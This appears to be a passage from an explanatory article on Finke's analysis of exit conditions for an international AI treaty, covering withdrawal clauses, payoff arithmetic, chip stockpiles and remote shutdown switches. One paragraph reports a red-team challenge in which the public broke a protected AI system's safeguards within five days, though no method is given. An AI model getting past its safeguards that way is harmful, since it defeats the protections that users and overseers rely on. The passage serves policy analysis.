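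| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months, after extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States left twice |
| MIRI draft (2025) | Unlimited | Twelve months, after extraordinary events | No state has adopted it |

A state that wants to leave a treaty usually judges for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. States can also stop complying without leaving. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, about three years before the treaty expired.

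The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives states another, narrower argument for leaving. A state may invoke an unforeseen change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining duties. Finke thinks the most likely case would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

### What an exit condition should do

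Finke ranks four properties that a condition for relaxing the limits should have. First, it should be accurate, so that it is met only when the danger has fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it with as little effort as possible and opponents of AI may try to block it. Second, it should leave governments enough control over their own affairs that they don't break the treaty. Third, it should be verifiable. Fourth, similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

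The ratings in the next table are Finke's.

| Condition | Accuracy | National control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | The limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | Developers can prepare for the day it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | States may dispute whether an exit is legitimate |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | Today's systems may be safe when later ones are not |
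| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | A state whose membership is essential can keep the limits in force |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts don't agree on how much is enough |
| A condition that members specify later | Not rated | High | Members may never agree on it |

Progress in safety is the most relevant condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but it is hard to test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Treaty members who had relaxed their limits after the first result would have been relying on a defence that was about to fail.

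An expert council could judge the evidence as a whole instead. But its members might weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the governments that appointed them, and few governments would let a council decide when their largest industry could resume. Counting incidents would be easier than judging all the evidence, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause some.

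Finke therefore recommends that members impose the limits first and settle the conditions for lifting them later. The ozone convention started with research and added limits afterwards, but Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Meanwhile, a member could leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. That is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

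The plan is weakest if the talks fail, because the limits would then expire. A government that wanted to resume the race would only have to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, and its companies could stockpile chips in the meantime. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and a sudden expiry could release all of it. Finke envisages raising the cap in steps, which would reduce the shock, but the members would have to agree on the steps too. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the limits continue until both the United States and China agree to relax them, so either country could keep them in place long after the danger had passed.

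### Exits that are too hard or too easy

A government that joins a treaty with no exit is betting on a technology it doesn't understand. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger is real. If the danger is real, the government gains 10 from the treaty. If it isn't, the government loses 20 under permanent limits, but only 5 if it can leave. Without an exit, its expected result is 6 minus 8, a loss of 2, so it stays out. With an exit, the result is 6 minus 2, a gain of 4, so it joins.

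But the government's rival can leave on the same terms. If the treaty becomes worthless once the rival leaves, and the government expects an 80% chance that the rival will leave while the danger is real, the expected benefit falls from 6 to 1.2. The treaty's burdens then outweigh its benefit, so the government stays out after all.

Large stocks of chips make an easy exit especially risky. On MIRI's assumptions, a country with 100,000 H100 chips could exceed the treaty's training limit within three hours of leaving, so the notice period would provide almost all the warning. The other members would probably start preparing to leave as soon as one gave notice, and the treaty might collapse before the notice period ended.

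To prevent this, MIRI's draft would require a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during its twelve months' notice, and the state would remain exposed to Article XII after it left. A small country might comply, but the United States would have to give up most of the world's AI compute just when it had decided that its supreme interests required AI, and nobody could force it to.

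The paper accepts that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and suggests some that don't depend on the departing state's goodwill. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could put important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left. Any of these would make a sudden exit less useful. But a government could also use switches meant to deter cheating to disable a rival's hospitals and power companies in an unrelated crisis, or hackers could take control of them. Each government would therefore have to trust the other with much more than the treaty itself required.
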